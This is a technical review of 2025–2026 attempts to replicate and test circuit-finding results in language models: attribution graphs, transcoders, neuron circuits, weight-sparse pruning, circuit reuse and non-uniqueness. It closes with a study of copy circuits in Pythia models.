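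In the extension, Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and connect only adjacent layers. This avoids tracing every combination of heads through which information can pass between distant layers, a number that grows exponentially with the distance. But it loses one of the main advantages of transcoders, because effects through the MLP layers are no longer linear and those edges again depend on gradients at one particular input. The team had tried alternatives, including multitoken transcoders, which replace attention layers with features, but reconstruction errors built up and error nodes dominated the graphs.

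The sums also explain a token's attention score but not its final attention weight, which depends on the other tokens' scores too. A head may attend to one token mainly because something lowered the scores of the others, and finding such cases still takes manual inspection. The labels for heads come from the prompt under study, and a head may do something else on other text. Anthropic's later tool HeadVis shows a head's attention patterns and outputs over a broad range of text, where its behaviour can differ considerably from its behaviour on a narrow dataset.

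## Attempts to repeat the attribution-graph results, 2025 to 2026

Outside researchers can't rerun Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because neither the model nor its transcoder is public. Every attempt to repeat them must therefore use a different model and feature dictionary, and either could change the result. But most of these attempts use open models, so anyone can check them.

### A known mechanism in GPT-2 small

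Goodfire, an interpretability company, chose a task whose mechanism researchers had worked out without a feature dictionary. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this behaviour to a group of MLP neurons that together raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones. The task is a good test for a cross-layer transcoder because the transcoder replaces the MLP layers, where these neurons are.

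The company trained its transcoder on 100 million tokens of web text. It has 49,152 features in each of the model's 12 layers, or 589,824 in total, with an average of 79 active. Its token accuracy was 59%, which presumably means that the replacement model and GPT-2 had the same top token that often. The researchers then computed an attribution graph for the prompt above, took the 16 features with the largest effects on each of the ten most likely tokens, and examined how those features behave with other years. The direct contribution of feature $f$ to the logit of end year $t$, when the start year is $s$, is

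$$a_f(s)\,\Big(\sum_{\ell}\mathbf{d}_f^{\ell}\Big)\cdot\mathbf{w}_t$$

where $a_f(s)$ is the feature's activation, $\mathbf{d}_f^{\ell}$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{w}_t$ is the direction the model reads for token $t$.

Many of the features were clearly relevant. The one with the largest effect on "18" is most active on later years in texts full of dates, and it promotes end years above 12, especially those above 60. It does this largely regardless of the start year, promoting 62 even when the war began in 1790. Other features depend narrowly on the start year, like entries in a lookup table. One contributes only for start years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11. A fairly influential feature promotes small numbers, which is the opposite of the task. Goodfire also found features that promote even numbers after odd ones, or multiples of 5, and these features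 have no clear counterpart in the 2023 account.

The formula suggests that the 62 example is less damaging than it looks. Only a feature's activation depends on the start year, so the start year changes how strongly the feature promotes end years, but not which ones it promotes. A single feature therefore can't compare the start year with the end year. Suppose one feature adds 2 to the logit of 62 for every start year, while another is active only for start years above 80 and subtracts 5 from the logits of all end years below 80. For 1790, the two together lower the logit of 62 by 3, even though the first still promotes it. Adding up the contributions of all the features would give a fairer comparison with the neurons, but Goodfire shows them one at a time.

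The features shown were also hand-selected because their interpretations were clear or interesting, so they don't show how many of the roughly 150 candidates make sense. Goodfire acknowledges that it chose the candidates from a single prompt, whereas the 2023 study combined many, and that averaging might have removed some distracting features. Its analysis uses direct contributions to the logits, without ablations. The work therefore shows that another group can train a cross-layer transcoder and find readable features with it, but not that those features make up the mechanism.

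### Public dictionaries and the Dallas example

Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, so few people could attempt such a replication until others shared trained dictionaries. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open-source library that computes attribution graphs and intervenes on their features. It works with public per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and the Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and with cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Earlier open-source circuit work had covered models of at most 2 billion parameters. Users can also build graphs for some of these models on the website Neuronpedia without writing code.

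The researchers used the library to repeat two of Anthropic's cases on Gemma-2-2B. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph again included Texas features between Dallas and Austin. When they multiplied the Texas activations by −4 and set California features to 10 times their original activations, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. In the second case, the model completed a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan's sport with "baloncesto en la NBA". When the researchers reversed the Spanish features, it continued in English with "basket for the Boston Celtics".

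This is good evidence that the cases are not specific to Claude, but the team was not independent. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original method, and the other two were in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The interventions were also strong, and the published cases don't compare them with equally strong interventions on random features.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, added that control. They used the same model and a public cross-layer dictionary, but grouped the features with a program that checks where each one is active on a few related prompts. For a pair such as Dallas and Oakland, they suppressed the groups for one city, its state and its state capital, and amplified the corresponding groups for the other. A swap succeeded if the model then gave the other city's answer. The random control used the same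 number of features from the same layers.

| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

For the state capitals, Birardi and Paulo also tried a set of the most influential features in the graph, chosen regardless of label, whose total influence matched that of the labelled groups. This worked for only 4.2% of pairs, so the labels carry information that the influence scores don't.

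The evidence for the reasoning chain is weaker. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried all seven combinations of the three groups and counted the best one. Swapping all three was best in only 15% of cases. Some of the other combinations change the answer features directly, so they could succeed even if the model never represented the state. A test of the chain would have to count only swaps of the state features and check that the answer features change as a result.

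The experiment also helps to show that the few features in a readable diagram can control the answer without accounting for most of how the model normally produces it. On Neuronpedia, the human-annotated diagram for the Dallas prompt has 21 features in five groups, and only 30% of the influence from the input to the output passes through them. The automatic version has 458 features and reaches 53%. Yet when Birardi and Paulo used the Dallas diagram as the target for swaps from the 49 other states, the human groups succeeded for 38 states and the automatic ones for 40.

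Dictionary training has also become easier. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an open library that trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. The transcoders for GPT-2 and this Llama model explained 70–80% of the variance in the activations they predict, and about 80% of the influence in their graphs passed through features instead of error nodes. The developers consider these results equivalent to those of closed implementations. Matching summary scores are a useful check on the software, but they don't show that the graphs contain the same mechanisms.

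### Whether open models plan their rhymes

Of all Anthropic's cases, the rhyming poem makes the boldest claim, because it implies that Haiku chooses a word and then writes a line that leads up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same behaviour in five Qwen-3 models and set two conditions for calling it planning:

- Forward planning: the model has an internal representation of a later word or concept, and this representation causes the model to produce it at least two tokens later.
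- Backward planning: the same representation also causes the model to write an earlier context that suits the word.

The second condition excludes many cases in which the model represents a later word but doesn't use it to choose the words before it. A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", and this might later cause it to write "Austin". But it would write "is" next even without that representation. Being able to read the later word from the activations is even weaker evidence, since a probe could predict the later words of a model that always repeats itself.

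The clearest positive result came from a test of planning one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose "an" to fit "accountant", which it hasn't written yet. The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Its graphs contained features for the coming word, and setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. In examples that the models got wrong, multiplying the features by five greatly improved performance on "an", but boosting random features didn't help. The interventions had little effect on "a", which is far more common and may be the default.

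An accountant feature might raise the logit of "an" simply because its direction is similar to the direction for "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features but held all other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, so the planning features seem to work largely through later features that promote "a" or "an".

For poetry, the researchers collected 985 first lines of couplets and had each model write the second line. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. To test for forward planning, they suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and amplified those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is fairly good evidence of planning, given how often they rhyme without intervention.

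They then tested whether the steered model had prepared for the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the line it had written under steering and from the original line, and had it complete both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had planned backwards from the rhyme, the steered line should have suited that rhyme better, but the model found the rhyme about equally often from both. The graphs suggest a simpler mechanism, in which the model writes most of the second line freely, detects that the line is about to end, and attends back to the first line to retrieve the sound.

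The Qwen result doesn't refute the original finding. Haiku may be more capable, and Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders, while Anthropic's team used a cross-layer one. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for identifying rhyme features also missed many of them, which may have weakened the steering. But the result does mean circuits for rhyming can differ a lot between models. In a small minority of couplets, larger Qwen models had an active feature for a particular word, such as "night", before writing "in the night".

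Other tests also found differences between open models. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that intervening at the line break could change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" tends to stay active on the line break after the first line, where a plan would be useful, and turns off after the second. A similar feature in Llama is not active on line breaks at all. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) draws the same distinction as Hanna and Ameisen between places where a probe can read the coming rhyme and places where replacing the activation changes it. Anyone who repeats the poetry case should test for the second, since a probe may be able to read the rhyme from an activation that has no effect on it.

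### The same steps in ordinary neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dropped the dictionary altogether in their replication, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They began with the subject-verb agreement test that had made neurons look like a poor basis for circuits, but they defined neurons as the activations inside an MLP layer, just before the layer combines them into its output. Marks and colleagues had used the coordinates of that output.

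In Llama 3.1 8B, this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller at the same faithfulness. Sparse autoencoder features still did somewhat better than neurons with integrated gradients, but switching to RelP closed the gap. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them almost eliminated the model's preference for the correct verb. The earlier advantage of features therefore came partly from the choice of baseline and partly from the attribution method.

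The researchers also tested the edges, which the original evaluation had left out. They started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, removed edges between them and measured how much of the behaviour remained. Keeping about a tenth of the candidate edges preserved more than 80% of it. The edge scores worked best when they counted only the direct effect of one neuron on another, excluding paths through the MLP layers in between.

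They then repeated the Dallas case in the instruction-tuned version of the model. RelP selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched Anthropic's: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, mostly in the way the group's label would suggest. When they suppressed the Texas group, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states. Turning down a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of the 50 such questions they tested.

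The match in groups is less striking because the researchers knew which groups to look for and left out more than nine-tenths of the selected neurons. Some neurons also fit their group's label only loosely. One in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'". The steering results are better evidence, although the researchers chose a strength for each group from a range of −4 to 4 times its normal activation.

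The Texas step appears with cross-layer transcoders in Claude and Gemma and with neurons in Llama, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of one dictionary. Because neurons are part of the model, their graphs need no error terms for MLP layers and don't change with a dictionary's random seed. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes how a trained dictionary can merge several steps into one, which neurons can't do. But since the Texas step also appears with neurons, finding it with transcoders is no evidence that transcoder features are the model's real units. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues report results only for neurons above an activation threshold, not for their tracing algorithm with neurons in place of the transcoder, so it is unclear how much the transcoder adds.

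A circuit made of neurons is still hard to interpret, because someone has to make sense of 257 neurons for one short question. Both methods also hold attention patterns fixed when they calculate effects, so agreement between them provides little evidence about why attention heads attend to particular tokens.

### Repeated results, disputed circuits

Another replication produced results much like the original's, but the replicator doubts the original conclusions. The circuits were found by pruning rather than attribution, so the replication doesn't test attribution graphs. It does show how a small, readable and apparently faithful circuit can be wrong.

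In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained new models at OpenAI in which nearly all weights are zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which the researchers hoped would let them read circuits directly from the model without a dictionary. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices between two tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

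To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node $i$ an adjustable number $\tau_i$ and kept the node only if this number was positive. They then trained these numbers to minimise an objective of the form

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of nodes kept})$$

while freezing every deleted node at its average activation. The weights stayed the same. At equal task performance, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models of similar ability. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

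Attribution scores a node by its estimated effect in the full model. Pruning instead searches for any set of nodes that can do the task once everything else is frozen, so it may find a solution that the full model doesn't use.

In February 2026, Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* repeated the work on models trained on simple English stories, using three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified version of indirect object identification, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. The main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits on the first two tasks, though only two of the sparse models did on the third, and the circuits looked interpretable. But Drori found four signs that the circuits didn't reflect what the full models were doing.

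- Nonsense tasks: Drori changed the correct answers so that male names called for "is" and female names for "when". The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10.
- Missing attention: in the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token. It still works because the remaining nodes respond almost only to names.
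- Changed roles: one node distinguishes questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one. Another responds to female names after pruning and to male names before it.
- Poor generalisation: for indirect object identification, Drori pruned on sentences whose two people had opposite genders. A circuit can solve these by using the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people have the same gender, only the first rule works. The full model was right on 81% of these sentences, yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs found circuits that almost always failed.

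The last test is the most convincing because it shows that the circuit leads to a wrong prediction about the model. A faithfulness score on familiar examples isn't enough to reveal this error, because both rules would score equally well on those examples.

Normalisation may explain part of the problem. Suppose 20 nodes in the full model each add 0.5 in the direction that favours "she", and the final residual stream has a size of 50. Normalisation divides their combined signal by that size, giving 10/50 = 0.2. If a pruned circuit keeps only one of these nodes, but pruning also shrinks the stream to 2.5, the signal is still 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, so the one node seems to have the same effect as all 20. When Drori held the divisors at their original values, the pruned circuits had to be much larger. Fixing the divisors improved generalisation in the larger model but worsened it in the smaller one.

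Drori's results don't transfer directly to the OpenAI circuits. Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori later thought that using averages might have been more faithful, although it would have taken about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

Gao and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on the pruned model. Their circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal from opening brackets over all the tokens so far. If each bracket counts as 1, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. They predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as flat, and the unpruned model did. Dense models of similar ability made the same error. These results support their account of the circuit much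 better than its small size does.

The OpenAI team doesn't appear to have replied to Drori directly. It had already conceded in its paper that ablating to the average is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require a stricter one. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a team member defends sparse weights as a straightforward way to ensure that interactions are sparse, despite a "terrible cost" in training. This defense is compatible with Drori's criticism, which concerns the pruning algorithm, not the models.

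A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of pruned circuits, in both OpenAI's coding model and Drori's story models. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have an interpretable role, far more than in dense models. So sparse training may well make models easier to understand, even if pruning sometimes gives the wrong explanation.

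A commenter on Drori's post had seen similar failures in other large graphs. With enough nodes to choose from, a search can remove important ones whose effects cancel, leaving the model's answer unchanged. The commenter suggests ablating random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, because a circuit that depends on this cancellation would then fail. The same concern applies to the feature circuits in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, which also came from optimising a mask.

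Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than pruned circuits, because the graphs are pruned without directly optimising task performance, but says that someone should check. Drori suggests testing this by looking for new prompts on which a graph gives a qualitatively wrong prediction about the model, as the pruned circuits did on prompts where both people had the same gender.

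## Whether the same circuit recurs, 2026

Drori's pruning runs found circuits that solved the same task by two different rules. If the circuit for a task changes between runs or examples, it's hard to present any one version as the model's mechanism. Several papers from 2026 measure how much circuits change but reach different conclusions about how much the changes matter.

### Measuring consistency and specificity

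Li and Subramani used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean expressions, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in a passage, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B. For each task they extracted circuits from 1,000 examples and measured accuracy on 200 others.

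Every example $i$ gets its own circuit $C_i$, which contains the top $K$% of units by attribution score. The task circuit $S_P$ then contains every unit that appears in at least a share $P$ of the example circuits. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If each example's circuit has 20 units and on average 15 of them are in the task circuit, reuse is 75%. The main results use $K$ = 10% and $P$ = 50%. With those settings, randomly chosen units would give reuse of about zero, because hardly any unit would appear in half of the examples.

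The specificity gap compares a task's own circuit with those of the other tasks. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ when the researchers ablate the circuit for task $B$. With six tasks,

$$\text{gap}(A) = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

If ablating the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 25 points on average, the gap is 35 points. Necessity, defined in the first section, instead compares the drop with the one from ablating a matched random set.

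| Units and method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur from example to example, but ablating the wrong task's circuit does about as much damage as ablating the right one. Neuron circuits recur less, but ablating the right task's circuit does much more damage than ablating the wrong one. Li and Subramani found this using zero ablation. Mean ablation gave similar results, with an EAP-IG gap of 1.6 points for circuits of heads and MLP blocks and 36.1 for neuron circuits.

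### Why component circuits look alike

Much of the component result comes from the MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks, so a 10% circuit has about 24 components. Its EAP-IG circuit for addition consists of 24 MLP blocks and no attention heads. A circuit like that will recur on every example, and removing it will ruin any task, but it reveals almost nothing about how the model adds.

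This also affects the necessity score. Only two MLP blocks remain outside the Gemma circuit for addition, so no properly matched random set exists. The set used instead must have been smaller or contained other components, which could easily make the circuit look more necessary than it is. The RelP circuits contain more heads in the Gemma models, and RelP's mean necessity is only 0.11.

To look for task-specific parts in overlapping circuits, Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into a shared part and the parts exclusive to each task. Ablating the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the exclusive parts usually hurt other tasks as much as their own. For addition, however, it removed 95% of accuracy on the task itself and 25% on the others, so component circuits can sometimes isolate something specific to a task.

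In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits share 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head sends most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Another attends to the tokens each task depends on, such as digits in addition, true and false in Boolean logic, and names in indirect object identification. That head does something relevant in each task, but it is a general-purpose component. Earlier studies treated shared heads as evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm. Merullo and colleagues found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for indirect object identification also served a task about coloured objects. Li and Subramani point out that such overlap could also arise because the model needs those heads for nearly everything.

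Although neuron reuse is low, some neurons do recur and matter. In Gemma 2 2B, an example's circuit contains about 24,000 neurons, while the average task circuit has 2,242, under 1% of the model's MLP neurons. Ablating that small set still does far more damage than ablating a random one. Reuse is low partly because the researchers gave every example such a large circuit. If the same 1,000 neurons produced the behavior on every example and noise filled the other 23,000 places, reuse would be about 4%. Noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because neurons recurred much less than components at every circuit size, including circuits of the top 1%.

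Circuits also change during training. Li and Subramani followed component circuits through ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model. They counted a unit as reused only if it appeared in at least 95% of examples. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion training tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task, then dropped and stayed below 27% on every task until the final stage of training. The necessity of the circuit for indirect object identification was 50–70% for most of training and 9–13% after that final stage. A circuit found at one checkpoint may therefore not describe a later checkpoint well, even on a task the model can already do.

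### Feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B

Li and Subramani tested whether sparse autoencoder features combine the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons, but only in Gemma-2-2B, and they describe the evidence as preliminary. They used Gemma Scope dictionaries for the residual stream after each layer, about 426,000 features in all. A feature with the same activation on the clean and corrupted prompts scores zero, so each example has only 10,700 to 31,100 features with nonzero scores. The circuit for each example contains the top 10% of those.

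| Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG | Components | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 91–100% on every task | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Specificity gap, as a share of baseline accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Mean size of a task circuit | about 23 | 2,242 | 226 |

Features behaved much like neurons. Their average reuse was higher mostly because of addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Without addition, the averages were about 12.6% for features and 10.5% for neurons. Feature reuse was between 2% and 5% on Boolean logic and the two ARC tasks. When Li and Subramani raised $P$ to 75%, reuse did not exceed 8.4% on any task.

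The specificity result is more encouraging. Ablating a task's own feature circuit removed all accuracy on addition and 55–72% of it on the colour question and the ARC tasks. But ablating other tasks' circuits still reduced accuracy on these four tasks by 26–31%, which is a large side effect of ablating a couple of hundred features.

Feature circuits needed only about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits for a similar effect. Some of this difference comes from the set-up, because 10% of all neurons is about 24,000, while 10% of the scored features is between about 1,100 and 3,100. The similar necessity is harder to explain this way. On the four tasks where ablation had a clear effect, necessity was 0.57–0.75 for features and 0.61–1.03 for neurons.

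The error terms might make the features look less important than they are. The dictionaries left 6% of the variance unexplained at the first layer and 53% at layer 22. During ablation, the researchers kept the errors at their values from the clean run, so any information about the answer in those errors remained.

The strangest result came from indirect object identification, where accuracy stayed at 100% after Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. When they instead ablated each example's own top 10% of features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the prompt template, while the features that identify the indirect object differ from example to example.

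That makes sense, since a feature for "Mary" can't help on a prompt about Alice and Bob. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because each example's own circuit has at least four times as many features as the shared set. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure for a task the model always gets right, because an ablation can remove most of the correct name's margin over the alternatives without changing the answer. Measuring both ablations by log-probability, with random feature sets of each size as controls, would show how little the shared features do.

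It may also be wrong to expect the same features on every prompt. A model could use the same procedure on two prompts but with different name features. A reader would call that one mechanism, but under the reuse measure it would count as a failure to recur. A fairer measure for such tasks would group features by role before comparing circuits, though researchers would then have to justify the groups.

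Li and Subramani also tried dictionaries four times as wide on the three tasks with the highest reuse. Reuse stayed the same on two of them and fell slightly on addition, so dictionary size doesn't seem to explain the result. They didn't retrain dictionaries from new seeds, which would change many of the features.

### Two attribution methods, two circuits

The choice between EAP-IG and RelP changes the circuit more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared units divided by the number of distinct units across both circuits. Two circuits of 24 components each that share nine have an index of 9/39, or about 0.23. If they share 17, the index is 17/31, or about 0.55.

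For the same task and model, component circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. The two methods agreed even less at the neuron level, with an index of 0.16. Their component scores on the same example had an average rank correlation of 0.36.

EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks and earlier layers, while RelP tends to select later layers, so each method is biased in ways that have little to do with the task. Li and Subramani's version of RelP also patches in the opposite direction, so some disagreement would remain even if both estimates were perfect.

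Still, anyone who publishes a list of units found with one method should expect someone replicating the work with the other to find mostly different units. The two methods agree more on broad patterns. In Gemma-2-2B, across tasks and kinds of unit, their reuse scores correlated at 0.92 and their specificity gaps at 0.87. The large differences between components and the finer units raise these correlations, but the results still support the general contrast between components and finer units.

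### Searching for a different circuit on purpose

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, asked whether one task can have several good circuits that barely overlap. They worked mainly on GPT-2, with edges between components as the units. Their search learns an on-off switch for each edge and sets everything outside the circuit to zero. (They call a subgraph that can do the task on its own under this condition a sheaf.) After finding one circuit $R$, they add a penalty for using its edges again:

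$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{task}} + a\,L_{\text{size}} + b\,L_{\text{rest}} + c\,L_{\text{repeat}}(R)$$

The first term rewards doing the task, the second rewards using few edges, and the third, which is new, penalizes leaving the rest of the model able to do the task. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ set the balance between them.

For indirect object identification, this gave two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. With either circuit removed, the rest of the model was right about 46% of the time, close to guessing between two names. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits reached at least 91% accuracy and overlapped by 5–11%. Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance. For the first pair, however, random selection from the roughly 32,500 edges would give about 46 shared edges,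 about half the actual number.

This is good evidence that a high score doesn't identify a unique circuit. The claim that these alternatives are all active while the model runs normally needs more support. Zeroing 96% of a model's edges puts it in a very unusual state, and an optimiser can select edges that work together only in that state. Drori's pruning method even found a circuit for a nonsense task.

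Two of the paper's other results suggest that a circuit's stability depends on how the search is set up. With Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep, circuits for indirect object identification from different random seeds overlapped by as little as 6.4% when the objective was only to get the answer right. When the objective was to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap was 34%. Many subgraphs can separate the right name from the wrong one, but fewer can also reproduce the rest of the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues also found that ACDC returned different circuits when they changed only the order in which it visited the heads within a layer, which has no meaning in the model.

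When Chen and colleagues repeated their own search 20 times, the resulting circuits for indirect object identification had only 11 edges in common, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. They take this as evidence against a common core. But adding runs can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union, so the ratio of shared edges to edges found in any run would fall for any noisy method. Each circuit keeps about 3% of the edges, so chance alone would leave practically no edge in all 20. The 11 shared edges also do over 90% of the task correctly on their own, which suggests that they are a common core.

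The researchers cut these 11 edges to three that reach 86.7%. The path runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of one attention head in layer 10, then to the output. Wang and colleagues found that this head, among others, lowers the right answer's logit in the full model, which suggests how such a small circuit could work. The circuit keeps what the head copies but removes the query and key inputs that steer its attention, so the head presumably attends about equally to every token. If it lowers a name's logit by 1 for each mention, the repeated name loses 2 and the right answer loses 1, which leaves the right answer with the higher logit. The full model uses a group of heads to steer attention, so counting mentions would be a shortcut that pruning created.

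Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three edges is necessary, because removing any one from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two reduces it to about 31%, well below chance. These numbers are odd for a single path, where removing one edge should already stop the signal and removing a second should add little. The edges must also affect the full model in some other way, and it would be worth finding out how before drawing conclusions from these results.

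### The non-uniqueness theorem

The same paper gives a mathematical reason to expect several circuits. Suppose six edges contribute 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 to the right answer's lead, and a circuit may keep three of them. There are 20 possible circuits but only 11 possible totals, the whole numbers from 6 to 16. By the pigeonhole principle, at least two circuits must have the same total. For example, 1 + 3 + 7 and 2 + 4 + 5 both make 11, and these two circuits share no edges.

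The theorem extends this to many prompts and outputs. It needs three assumptions:

- Each edge adds its own term to the residual stream, and removing the edge just removes that term. The proof leaves out normalisation.
- The effects of edges on the output are approximately linear, so the effect of a circuit is close to the sum of its edges' separate effects.
- On every prompt, the model's top logit leads the next by at least $\gamma$, and the circuit's logits are all within $\delta < \gamma/2$ of the model's. The top token then can't change, because it can lose at most $\delta$ while a rival gains at most $\delta$.

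Now list an edge's effect on every output for every prompt as a vector with $D$ entries, none larger than $B$ in absolute value. For circuits with $s$ edges, each entry of the total lies between $-sB$ and $sB$. Dividing this range into steps of size $\delta$ gives at most

$$\left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

boxes. If there are more possible circuits than boxes, two of them must fall in the same box and have nearly equal effects. If one box contains enough circuits, at least two of them must also overlap very little, because only so many circuits can overlap heavily with any given one.

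Two circuits in the same box agree with each other, but not necessarily with the full model. If some edges worked against the right answer, two circuits could both total −3 and both be wrong. In the proof, their agreement with the model comes from the third assumption, that each circuit's logits are close to the model's. So the theorem proves that if there are enough good circuits, some of them will differ a lot, but not that good circuits exist.

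The counting condition is also hard to meet, because the number of boxes grows exponentially with $D$. In the proof, an edge is one head's or MLP block's contribution to the residual stream, which gives GPT-2 small 12 × 13 = 156 edges. Keeping 16 of them allows about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ circuits. Even with steps as coarse as $\delta = B$, each entry has 33 possible values, so boxes outnumber circuits once $D$ reaches 15. Measuring a single number on each of 15 prompts is enough to reach that limit, even without requiring low overlap. The finer graph in the experiments has far more combinations, but it also has edges between components, whose effects are harder to treat as separate terms in a sum. The theorem makes non-uniqueness plausible, but most of the evidence comes from the experiments.

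### Different edges, apparently the same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also reports circuits with different edges, but goes on to test whether the differences affect what the circuits do. Jingcheng Niu worked on both papers.

The models' task was to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again, and the model should predict the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common in the models' training data, and added a mixed condition. The rule is the same for every band, so any difference between the circuits comes from the words or from the search. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and collected 75 circuits.

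In all five models, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, which at first made the circuits look specialised. In the largest model, the Jaccard index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Both are low, so even repeating the search within a band produced quite different edges.

To see whether band-specific edges do a band-specific job, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges unique to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. Transfer efficiency is

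$$\text{TE} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other bands}}{\text{gain on the edges' own band}}$$

If edges found using only rare words raise accuracy by 50 points on rare words and 48 points on other words, TE is 48/50, or 0.96. Measured TE ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest, so edges found with rare words helped nearly as much on common ones. Their small advantage on rare words disappeared under zero ablation and wasn't statistically significant under mean ablation.

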